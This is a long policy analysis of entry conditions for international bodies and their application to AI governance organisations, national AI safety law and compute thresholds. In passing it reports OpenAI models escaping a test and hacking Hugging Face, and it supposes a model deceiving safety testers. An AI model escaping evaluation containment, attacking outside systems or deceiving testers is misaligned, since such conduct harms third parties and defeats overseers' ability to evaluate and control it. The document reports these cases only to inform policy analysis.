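Adopting the founders' practices before joining can also show that a government is serious. Passing an unpopular law and hiring inspectors shows this if a government without that intention would find the same steps too burdensome. Two hundred trained inspectors are therefore a much better signal than a statute, which a government can easily pass and then ignore.

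Form conditions also help where members vote, because an applicant can prove that it has a law, and a member that objects anyway has to find another excuse. Whether safeguards produce good results is more a matter of judgement, so a hostile member can more easily pass off a political refusal as a technical one.

### Institutions copied without their substance

Applicants respond to what the founders check, and the easiest response is often to copy its appearance. Pritchett and his co-authors use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for cases where an organisation adopts the outward form of successful organisations elsewhere, which hides its failure to do what they do. The term comes from biology, where it covers cases such as an edible butterfly that predators avoid because it resembles an unpalatable one.

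Mozambique's public finances are the most useful case because donors had graded both the rules and how officials applied them. After its civil war, the country revised its budget laws and introduced a modern information system to manage public money. By the donors' criteria, its system was stronger than any other in Africa except those of South Africa and Mauritius. But its grades averaged a B for laws and procedures and a C for what officials did with them. Ministry officials complained that the new system demanded management skills they did not have, and that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

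The contrast is starker in the Solomon Islands, where an international mission to restore security and justice produced a state-of-the-art courthouse. It hosted proceedings only twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases grew. These cases show that a reviewer who looks only at laws and buildings can overrate a state. Pritchett and colleagues chose them to illustrate the problem, however, so they do not show how common it is, and the gap between a B and a C is modest.

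Outside rewards make empty copying more attractive. UNU-WIDER's *The Development Process*, a research brief from a United Nations institute, warns that conditions attached to aid can encourage imitation and discourage experiment. Entry conditions work in much the same way, because they reward a government for adopting an institution that outsiders have named.

Krause thinks critics of mimicry go too far, because good institutions often begin as copies. In the late nineteenth century Japan modelled its postal system on Britain's, its police on France's and its army on Prussia's, and then adapted them. Chile and Sweden similarly borrowed budget reforms. Krause distinguishes such borrowing from insincere copying, in which a government adopts an institution to satisfy donors, and from "institutional ventriloquism", in which outside consultants plan and carry out reforms for a state too fragmented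 to act for itself. Krause's institute and the World Bank studied eight countries recovering from conflict and found that seven had tried to introduce multi-year budget frameworks but only one had succeeded.

Japan's example supports letting states borrow freely more than it supports making them borrow. The Japanese government chose its own models and had to deal with the results. An applicant adopts the model the founders chose and is admitted once the law is in place, whether or not the law works. Some governments will still turn that law into a working system, particularly if members keep checking after entry.

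The ferry example shows how copying can make resemblance weaker evidence of safety. Suppose the founders announce the form condition, and half of the 24 adequate states that lack the form adopt it. Half of the 16 inadequate states that lack it also adopt it, but only on paper. Now 16 + 12 = 28 adequate states have the form, and so do 4 + 8 = 12 inadequate ones. Only 70% of the states with the form are adequate, barely more than the 67% of all applicants. The founders make 12 false exclusions and 12 false admissions. Lax review makes fewer of each, as long as applicants do not also learn to fool the reviewers.

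The danger varies with the task. Pritchett and colleagues accept that some problems have a technical solution that works almost anywhere, such as a cheap vaccine. Their doubts are mainly about work that depends on many people using their own judgement when dealing with the public, such as running courts or schools. A rule that every ferry must carry enough life jackets is more like the vaccine, so founders can reasonably insist on it. An inspection system depends on whether a badly paid inspector will order a powerful owner's ferry to stay in port, which is hard to predict from the text of an inspection law.

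### A test from employment law

Employers also have to choose people whose future conduct they cannot observe, and they often ask for credentials their existing staff happen to have. American law has developed a test for such requirements, beginning with the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971).

A Duke Power station in North Carolina had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company let Black employees work only in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. It dropped that policy when the Civil Rights Act was about to ban it, and then required a high-school diploma for transfer out of the labour department. It had required one for jobs in most other departments since 1955. On the day the ban took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work outside the labour department.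 Across the state, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

A vice-president testified that the company expected the requirements to improve the general quality of the workforce, but the company had not properly studied whether they predicted performance. The best evidence that they were unnecessary was that white employees hired before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs satisfactorily and win promotion without diplomas. Like founding members, these employees had never had to meet the condition that kept others out.

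The Supreme Court ruled for the Black employees. It held that if a requirement excludes Black applicants at a higher rate, the employer must show that the requirement is related to job performance, even if the employer meant no harm. The Court allowed testing but wanted tests to measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". It did not require employers to prefer less qualified applicants.

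For an international body, the equivalent question is whether an entry condition measures a state's fitness for the body's work. The International Energy Agency's reserve requirement does, but its requirement of OECD membership is more like Duke Power's diploma requirement. The reasoning about Duke Power's existing staff also applies here, because if founders have worked well without meeting a condition, that is evidence that newcomers could too. France's years in the Nuclear Suppliers Group while outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty provide some evidence of this, though it is mixed.

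Much depends on who has to prove that a standard is relevant, and American lawyers still dispute this. In 1989 the Supreme Court left the burden of persuasion with the workers, and in 1991 Congress moved it back to the employer. Under the 1991 law, workers must first show that a particular practice affects one group more heavily, and the employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the workers can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that affects the group less and that the employer refuses to adopt.

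In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel proposed a much easier test for employers in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. Under this test, job requirements would be presumed relevant, and only irrational or arbitrary ones would be unlawful. Former officials who had enforced the law replied that this contradicts both the statute and Supreme Court precedent, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

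If founders had the same presumption, almost any copied practice would survive, since people can nearly always think of some way a familiar institution might help. Founders should carry the burden of proof, because they wrote the condition and know why, while the applicant had no part in it. But the Office of Legal Counsel has a serious worry that, under the older approach, employers who fear lawsuits over unequal results will start to hire by race. Founders who had to answer for every condition that poor states failed more often might likewise admit a few states from each region, whether or not they were safe. Founders should therefore have to defend a condition's relevance, but not the uneven results of a relevant condition.

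### Where the comparison with job applicants fails

A rejected job applicant can ask a court to decide whether a requirement was relevant. A state refused entry to an international body usually has no such court, so the members that wrote the condition also judge whether it is fair. Members can use the employment test when drafting conditions, and outsiders can use it to criticize those conditions, but an applicant state cannot enforce it.

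Excluding a country because of its institutions also differs morally from rejecting a job applicant because of race. The law protects applicants from racial discrimination because they cannot change their race and because employers had long used it to exclude them. A government can usually change its institutions, and founders do not wrong it merely by considering how it regulates ferries. Mistakenly excluding a country mainly harms its citizens, who may lose the protection or trade that membership brings.

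Founders also have far less evidence than a large employer. The guidelines that the Supreme Court cited called for data showing that a test predicted important parts of the work. An employer with thousands of staff can compare test scores with later performance. The ferry body has a few dozen member states and perhaps one major sinking in several years, which is too little data to show whether annual inspections predict safety. Founders can reasonably offer instead a careful explanation of how the condition prevents harm, supported by whatever cases exist.

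Admission is also harder to undo than hiring. A company can dismiss a bad employee, but many bodies cannot easily expel a member, and under a consensus rule that member can obstruct everyone else, so these bodies have reason to be more cautious than an employer. But an unsafe worker whom a power station rejects is no longer a danger to the station, while an unsafe state that the founders refuse goes on running ferries in the same sea. A strict entry standard can therefore keep unsafe states out of a body without reducing the danger they pose.

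### Four questions for any entry condition

The employment test has to be looser for states, but it still leaves four questions that founders should be able to answer about each condition:

1. How would the harm that the body exists to prevent become more likely if it admitted a state without this law, office or status?
2. How have states performed without it, including the founders before they adopted it, and how have states performed with it? A few well-documented cases are worth more than a general impression that the founders are safe.
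3. How cheaply could an unsafe state meet it on paper? A statute is cheap, while a staff of inspectors who have kept ferries in port is expensive to fake.
4. Could the members use another test that admits more of the safe states, and would its mistakes cost less overall? The answer has to assume the reviewers that the body can actually afford, and to count the harm that a state can do from outside as well as from within.

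## How existing and proposed AI bodies admit states

States have set up several AI bodies since 2020, but none inspects its members' AI developers the way the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants. Most exist to share research, agree on principles or widen access to the technology. Their entry terms mainly concern what a government has endorsed and whether it took part in the founding. Meeting those terms is little evidence that a government could stop a company from releasing a dangerous system.

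### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which promotes responsible AI with the help of more than 500 specialists, publishes detailed entry terms. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it in 2020. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI, and it now has 46 member countries as well as the EU. According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, a new member pays EUR 20,000 a year and must meet, and go on meeting, three conditions:

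- adherence to the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, a set of principles from 2019
- a proactive role, at home and abroad, in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights"
- the capacity to nominate experts who know enough about AI to inform the partnership's work

A government applies by email. If a preliminary review is favourable, the secretariat may invite the government to fill in a form and to observe meetings while the members consider its application. The members receive the form unchanged. They decide by consensus, which leaves them discretion. According to Davis, this kind of discretion lets geopolitical alignment count for more than policy.

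The condition on experts is the easiest to defend, because the partnership relies on experts and a country without any would have little to contribute. The requirement to adhere to the Recommendation codifies what most of the founders already did. Of the fourteen founding countries, all but India and Singapore belonged to the OECD, which had adopted the text a year earlier. This requirement is also easy to meet, since a government can endorse principles without changing any law.

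The rights condition names no law, threshold or outside assessment that an applicant must satisfy, although it looks more demanding. The membership list gives some idea of how the members apply the condition. All 38 OECD countries belong to GPAI, and 16 of them came in through the merger, so nobody tested them against the conditions for new applicants. The other eight members are Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia, Singapore, and the only two countries to have joined since the merger, Malta and Saudi Arabia.

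Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy that bans political parties and holds no national elections. Under the Recommendation it had to endorse, those who develop and use AI should respect human rights and democratic values. If the members had read the rights condition as a test of a country's general record, they could hardly have admitted Saudi Arabia. They may have read it only as a condition on AI policy, and the Saudi government can point to its national AI ethics principles and to an AI ethics research centre in Riyadh that works under UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. One admission also doesn't show how many governments the members have turned away or discouraged from applying.

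Even so, the condition evidently doesn't keep out every state that differs politically from the founders. GPAI can be lenient because it makes no binding rules and guards no weapons secrets, so wrongly admitting a state does little harm. An agency that shared details of dangerous models could not safely be as lenient.

### Bodies that favour states present at the start

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It links government offices that test advanced AI models and develop testing methods. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

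The original name of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggested that a member needed a safety institute, but the founders didn't all meet that standard. Australia announced its institute only in November 2025, a year after it helped to found the network, and the EU takes part through its AI Office, which also enforces EU law. The founding mission statement sets priorities for joint work, such as research and testing, but gives no procedure for applying. A government that wants to join therefore has to persuade the existing members, and it can't know in advance whether setting up an institute would be enough. Joint testing requires staff who can run the tests, so the members have a practical reason to limit membership. That reason supports requiring competent testers, whatever kind of office employs them.

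The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has taken a more formal route. Its convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, commits the parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI systems are used. The preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states that share the same values (Council of Europe, 2024), but the final clauses do not test those values directly. They open the convention for signature to the organisation's members, the EU and the non-members that took part in the drafting. Any other state can join only after the convention is in force, and needs an invitation that every party has consented to.

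Canada, Israel and Japan are not members of the Council of Europe, but they helped to draft its AI convention and so could sign it without anyone's permission. Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists all three as signatories. India and Kenya took no part in the drafting, so either would need the agreement of all the parties to join, however good its AI laws were. The convention treats states unequally in who may join without an invitation, but it does not require signatories to have such laws already. It imposes duties on those that ratify, as the EU did on 15 May 2026, so it is meant to constrain its parties more than to screen them.

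### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and its governance. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that the signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

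Countries could still join the founding group after the ceremony. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) reports that by 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman put the number of founding members at 38 and was inviting more countries to join.

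These countries became founding members by signing the agreement, before most had completed approval at home. China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify it, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. The Russian government accepted it later that month, according to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

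According to CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), the agreement has provisions on membership and decision-making, and joining will not affect a country's cooperation with others or place unnecessary constraints on its AI development. Neither this report nor the foreign ministry's account of the signing explains what a later applicant must show or who would decide on its application. The difference between an organisation that any state may join by signing and one whose members can refuse an applicant would be hard to see until an unwelcome state applied. So far, 37 governments besides China have joined, and the Chinese accounts mention no test of their values or safeguards.

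If entry stays open, membership will be poor evidence of safe conduct, as it is under the chemical weapons ban. But parties to that ban must destroy their stockpiles and admit inspectors, whereas the Shanghai body's first priority is helping developing countries build AI capacity, which requires far fewer duties of members.

The founders' choices could still matter because the organisation's functions include harmonising technical standards, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states. If the organisation later made such standards a condition of joint projects or of access to shared systems, newcomers might have to adapt to Chinese practice, just as they might to American or British practice elsewhere.

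Governments can join more than one of these bodies. Brazil and Serbia belong to GPAI and have signed the Shanghai agreement, and Georgia has signed both that agreement and the Council of Europe convention. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, three weeks before it signed in Shanghai. Pax Silica rests on a nonbinding declaration that had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

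The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance requires no separate accession. All 193 UN members could take part when it first met in Geneva in July 2026. It is a forum for discussion, however, and Tanner and colleagues report that its mandate so far covers only one more meeting.

### Do entry rules follow from what a body values?

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions in June, a month before the signing. They classified how each one admits members and scored how much its founding text emphasises various principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1. They then combined five of these scores into an index:

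orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative result means that rights and safety dominate, while a positive one means that sovereignty, development and openness do.

| How states enter | Instruments | Orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | GPAI, safety institute network, G7 Hiroshima Process, Council of Europe convention | −1.5 to −1.0 |
| Capability | OECD AI Principles | −1.0 |
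| Region | EU AI Act, ASEAN guide, African Union strategy | −2.0 to +1.5 |
| Club | Bletchley summit, Seoul summit, BRICS statement | −1.0 to +2.0 |
| Open to all states | UN dialogue and scientific panel, UNESCO recommendation, China's 2023 AI governance initiative, Shanghai organisation | 0 to +2.0 |

All four bodies classed as screening by values lean towards rights and safety, while none of the bodies open to all states does. Guey and colleagues conclude that the Shanghai organisation would fill an empty position, because no established multilateral body combines universal entry, without a values test, with an agenda centred on development. The only initiative near it on their map is China's own from 2023, which was a declaration, not an organisation.

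The general pattern is plausible, since a body that wants every government to join can't easily insist on principles that many of them reject. But the sample somewhat exaggerates it. The sample consists of prominent cases chosen to represent four blocs, one Western and another led by China, so some division between blocs was likely. The BRICS statement also has the same +2.0 as the Shanghai organisation, although BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, has closed membership.

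Whether the position is empty depends on where one draws its boundary. UNESCO's recommendation is open to all states, emphasises development as much as the Shanghai organisation does, and scores +1.0. The paper places it near the centre of the map because it is also based on human rights, but China's initiative scores only half a point higher. The index is also lopsided, because a text that gave full weight to all five principles would score 3 − 2 = +1 and appear to favour sovereignty and development.

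Some of the entry labels are debatable too. The paper classes GPAI as screening by values, but GPAI also requires members to be able to supply experts, and it has admitted Saudi Arabia. The paper acknowledges that reasonable readers might score some cases differently and that agreement between separate coders was not formally tested. The data was released so that others could check.

They also coded the Shanghai organisation from its proposed design, when it had little more than a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, while several of the comparison cases were finished legal texts. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth at a university in Rio de Janeiro, and both China and Brazil later became founding members. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the coding, though it doesn't invalidate the scores.

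The paper predicted that the organisation's members would be mostly developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies, and that few would also belong to GPAI. The signatories named so far broadly fit, though Brazil and Serbia are also GPAI members. The paper also predicted that the founding arrangements would impose no political or values-based conditions. Chinese descriptions of the agreement are consistent with this, but the terms for later members will be a better test.

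For a future safety agency, the most important feature of the table is that no entry category is based on whether a country has an adequate system for overseeing AI developers. Under a values test, a government has to share the founders' principles, and open entry has no conditions. A country could join under either without anyone in the country being able to examine a dangerous model.

### Certifying countries and restricting trade

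Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a scheme that would test oversight directly. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions. It would not certify individual companies or models, because national regulators would continue to supervise those. The scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The organisation adopts minimum standards for how a state oversees civilian AI.
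2. It examines each state's oversight and certifies those that meet the standards.
3. Participating states ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions.
4. They can also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs for AI to those jurisdictions.

The organisation could make the import and export restrictions part of the standard, so a state would have to apply them to other states to keep its own certificate. The proposal draws on the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the FATF.

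Suppose a company in an uncertified country makes a medical scanner that uses AI to read images. Hospitals in certified countries could no longer import the scanner, so the company would have a strong reason to press its government for better regulation. The standard can therefore constrain states much more than GPAI's conditions can. It also reduces the danger from unsafe states left outside, because they would have fewer customers for their AI and fewer chips to build more.

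Under the same restrictions, a country wrongly denied a certificate could lose export markets and access to hardware, whereas a country that GPAI wrongly refuses loses a seat at some meetings. The certifiers would therefore need a good answer to an applicant that achieves the same safety by other means. Trade restrictions also would not stop someone in an uncertified country from publishing a model's files online or using a model to attack foreign computers. Customs officers might recognise the AI in a scanner, but they could hardly tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design an office chair. How much ordinary trade the ban covered would depend on the meaning of "embody".

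The proposal expects certification to become possible as international actors agree on the risks and on minimum standards, but it doesn't specify which states would have to agree first. Large importers would have an advantage. If the United States and the EU began the scheme together, exporters would need access to those markets whether or not their own governments had helped write the standards. A large exporter would also have leverage. Refusing a certificate to a small country would barely affect the members' trade, but refusing one to China would disrupt much of it, so members would be tempted to judge China more leniently or write the standards with China in mind. The FATF's record suggests that this worry is realistic, since small offshore centres faced blacklisting while the United States failed the FATF's ownership standard.

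### The call for a body that enforces standards

On 21 September 2026, twenty countries and the European Union called for international cooperation to keep AI under human control, including exploring a new body to set and enforce standards. The office of the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, issued the statement as world leaders prepared to discuss AI at the UN General Assembly. Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026), relaying an Al Jazeera report, names Germany, South Africa, Canada, Australia, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore among the supporters. South Africa and the Emirates are outside GPAI, so the supporters differ somewhat from the group that wrote GPAI's terms.

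A call to explore a body comes well before a draft treaty and leaves open who would write the first standard. The twenty governments could agree on a text with the EU and then invite others to accept it, as the United States and Britain did with their bank capital rules. This would be quicker, but later applicants would have to accept rules they had no part in writing. The twenty governments could instead negotiate with all UN members, which would give more governments a say but might produce a text too vague to enforce. In the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments ranked building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

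Where AI is developed also limits the choice. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A body that included neither could apply its rules only to developers with about a tenth of that capacity. Its founders would therefore have a strong reason to include at least one of the two in the drafting, and that government would probably propose its own rules as the text.

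## Which states would fail AI entry terms modelled on US or UK practice

The United States and Britain have little national law that an entry standard modelled on their practice could copy. Both governments test advanced AI models by agreement with the companies that build them, and the binding duties in the United States come from state law.

### What the two countries do

The UK and US governments each have an office that tests AI models. The UK office opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US office became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In August 2024, the US office signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, and later that year the two offices jointly tested a model from each company. Companies take part voluntarily, and neither office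 has the legal power to stop a release.

California, New York and Illinois have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster.

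Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before any state required one, so these laws partly codify what leading companies were already doing. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

The United States has no binding federal AI safety statute. Members of Congress have put forward several bills, but none had become law by early December 2026. The White House instead has a voluntary accord, signed in September. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

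Britain has less AI law than California. Its government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, surveys national measures and lists AI laws in Japan and South Korea but only the institute's testing for Britain. That testing is substantial, since the institute's first trends report drew on evaluations of more than 30 advanced systems.

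American practice is also changing quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November a state report recommended that California set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies, require independent testing throughout a model's life and take the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law. Founders who copied the statutes of 2026 would be asking other countries to adopt rules that California's government considers too weak. California's choices matter abroad even without an international body, according to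 *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Marta Ziosi and others on putting SB 53 into practice.

### Six draft conditions

The table lists six entry conditions based on this practice. Each plausibly serves a safety purpose but requires a specific arrangement for which another country could reasonably substitute its own.

| Draft condition | Safety function | American or British form | Where form alone would be the obstacle |
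|---|---|---|---|
| The state has an AI safety institute | The government has people who can examine a model | A separate office with that title | An EU country that relies on the EU's AI Office |
| The institute tests models before release by agreement with developers | Testers find dangerous abilities while the developer can still hold the model back | Voluntary agreement | The EU, whose law obliges developers to evaluate their models |
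| Developers publish safety frameworks | Developers commit to limits that others can check | Publication by the company | The EU, where the full framework goes to the regulator |
| Safety law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Duties fall on the riskiest models and spare small developers | The number, and compute as the measure | The EU, which uses 10²⁵ |
| Developers report AI incidents to a public authority | Governments and other developers can respond | A law specific to AI | China, where a general rule covers serious network incidents |
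| A private auditor checks developers every year | Someone other than the developer checks its claims | A private auditor | A country that sends its own qualified inspectors |

The first condition, read literally, would exclude both founders, since neither office now has "safety" in its name. A drafter would immediately add "or equivalent body", because founders easily notice that a form condition is bad when it excludes them.

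A requirement to publish frameworks is harder to classify. A public framework lets researchers, journalists and rival companies notice when a developer lowers its own standard, but a developer can give a regulator details it would never publish, such as how someone might get around its safeguards. The founders could reasonably insist that someone outside the company be able to hold it to its framework, but they would need a further argument for requiring the framework to be public.

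A private auditor has no obvious advantage over a state inspector. The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, while a state inspector may face pressure from a government that wants its national champion to succeed. California recently addressed this conflict of interest among auditors with AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to the governor.

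### The compute threshold as a test case

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used in training, above which a law applies. A common approximation for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In the formula, parameters are only those adjustable numbers that a model uses for each piece of text, and tokens are the words and parts of words in its training data. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, released in December 2024. The formula gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

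| Training run | Operations | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Invented model: 200 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Invented model: 500 billion parameters, 50 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach. California's statute sets a fixed threshold, although a state department must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by January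 2027.

A condition that required a threshold of exactly 10²⁶ would exclude the EU because its lower threshold covers more models than California's. Adding "or lower" to the condition would fix this. Information that Anthropic released in December 2026 suggests a more serious problem, which is that 10²⁶ is too high to cover many of the most capable models.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure comes from the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. California also counts later training, so these models fall below its 10²⁶ threshold. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post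 that the largest Claude models could still exceed the threshold, because the figure covers only "most" of them.

If even one of Anthropic's models is above the compute threshold, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California law. But several of the duties apply to particular models. For example, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations does not legally count as one, however capable it is.

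The consequences would be worse in a country whose only frontier developer had never crossed the threshold. If that country copied California's definition word for word, it would satisfy the draft condition, but its law would place no duties on anybody. The EU would fail the same condition even though it would be regulating that developer's models. The condition can therefore wrongly admit one applicant and wrongly exclude another at the same time, and neither mistake depends on unusual facts.

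Better training methods will probably widen the gap. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). BackslashN worried mainly about international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a smaller training run can take place on a cluster that nobody monitors. An AI agency would have the same weakness if it admitted states that monitored only their largest clusters.

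Lowering the threshold also has drawbacks. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ operations because it could burden small developers and so help the richest laboratories. He put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's figures imply that most of the year's Claude models exceeded the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten, if at all. The concern about small companies is still fair, but legislators can address it directly, as California does by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million.

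Compute remains attractive to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. Researchers have proposed other measures, including pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. An entry standard that used loss instead of compute would still need some test of dangerous abilities.

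### How six jurisdictions would fare

The next table applies the draft conditions to the United States, Britain, the EU, China, India and Kenya. The EU is included, although it is not a state, because it regulates advanced models for all its members.

| | Safety institute | Testing by agreement | Published frameworks | 10²⁶ threshold | AI incident reports | Private audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
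| United States | Yes | Yes | State law | State law | State law | Illinois from 2028; voluntary accord |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Voluntary | No | No AI-specific duty | No |
| European Union | AI Office | Compulsory evaluation | Mainly to the regulator | No, 10²⁵ | Yes | Outside evaluators under a voluntary code |
| China | Association of institutes | Compulsory assessment | Some, voluntary | No | General rule | State assessment |
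| India | Yes | No | No | No | Attacks on AI systems | No |
| Kenya | No | No | No | No | General rule | No |

The United States would pass only if the agency counts the laws of individual states and companies' voluntary promises. On federal law alone, it would fail the last four conditions. Britain would fail three even on a generous reading. A standard based on both countries' practice would therefore exclude Britain if Britain had to apply, but as a founding member it would not have to.

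The EU would fail almost entirely on points of form. Its law already makes developers assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models, and the Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it. A voluntary code that spells out these duties also expects developers to use independent outside evaluators in most cases. Developers who follow the code send their safety frameworks to the AI Office and publish summaries only where that would help to reduce risk. There are still some doubts about substance, because the Commission gained the power to fine model developers only in August 2026 and developers still do much of the testing themselves. But developers also do much of the testing in Britain, which has no such law, so these doubts would not justify excluding the EU while Britain has a seat.

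### China's compulsory assessments

China would fail all six conditions if the agency read them strictly, though some of those failures would be weak evidence about safety. It has no single government safety institute, but several research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 as a counterpart to the institutes abroad. Its regulators do not need a company's agreement to test a model. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The duty does not depend on training compute, so it applies to a service built on DeepSeek-V3, which falls below both the EU's and California's compute thresholds.

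China also requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours. The rule covers harm from faulty software as well as from attacks, so it would apply to some accidents involving AI agents. This system would fail an entry condition that required an AI-specific law with a 15-day deadline, even though it is faster. But the rule does not fully replace an AI-specific law. A developer that discovered its model deceiving safety testers might have no network damage to report, whereas California's law covers some such deception even if nobody is hurt.

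China's compulsory tests leave a real safety gap in what they cover. Under the technical requirements issued in 2024, companies had to run at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of answers had to be acceptable. Most of those risks concerned what a chatbot might say, including political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. A model could pass even if it was very good at helping someone break into a power station's computers. China's content assessment therefore does not meet the recommendation of the World Internet Conference, whose writing group was Chinese, to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

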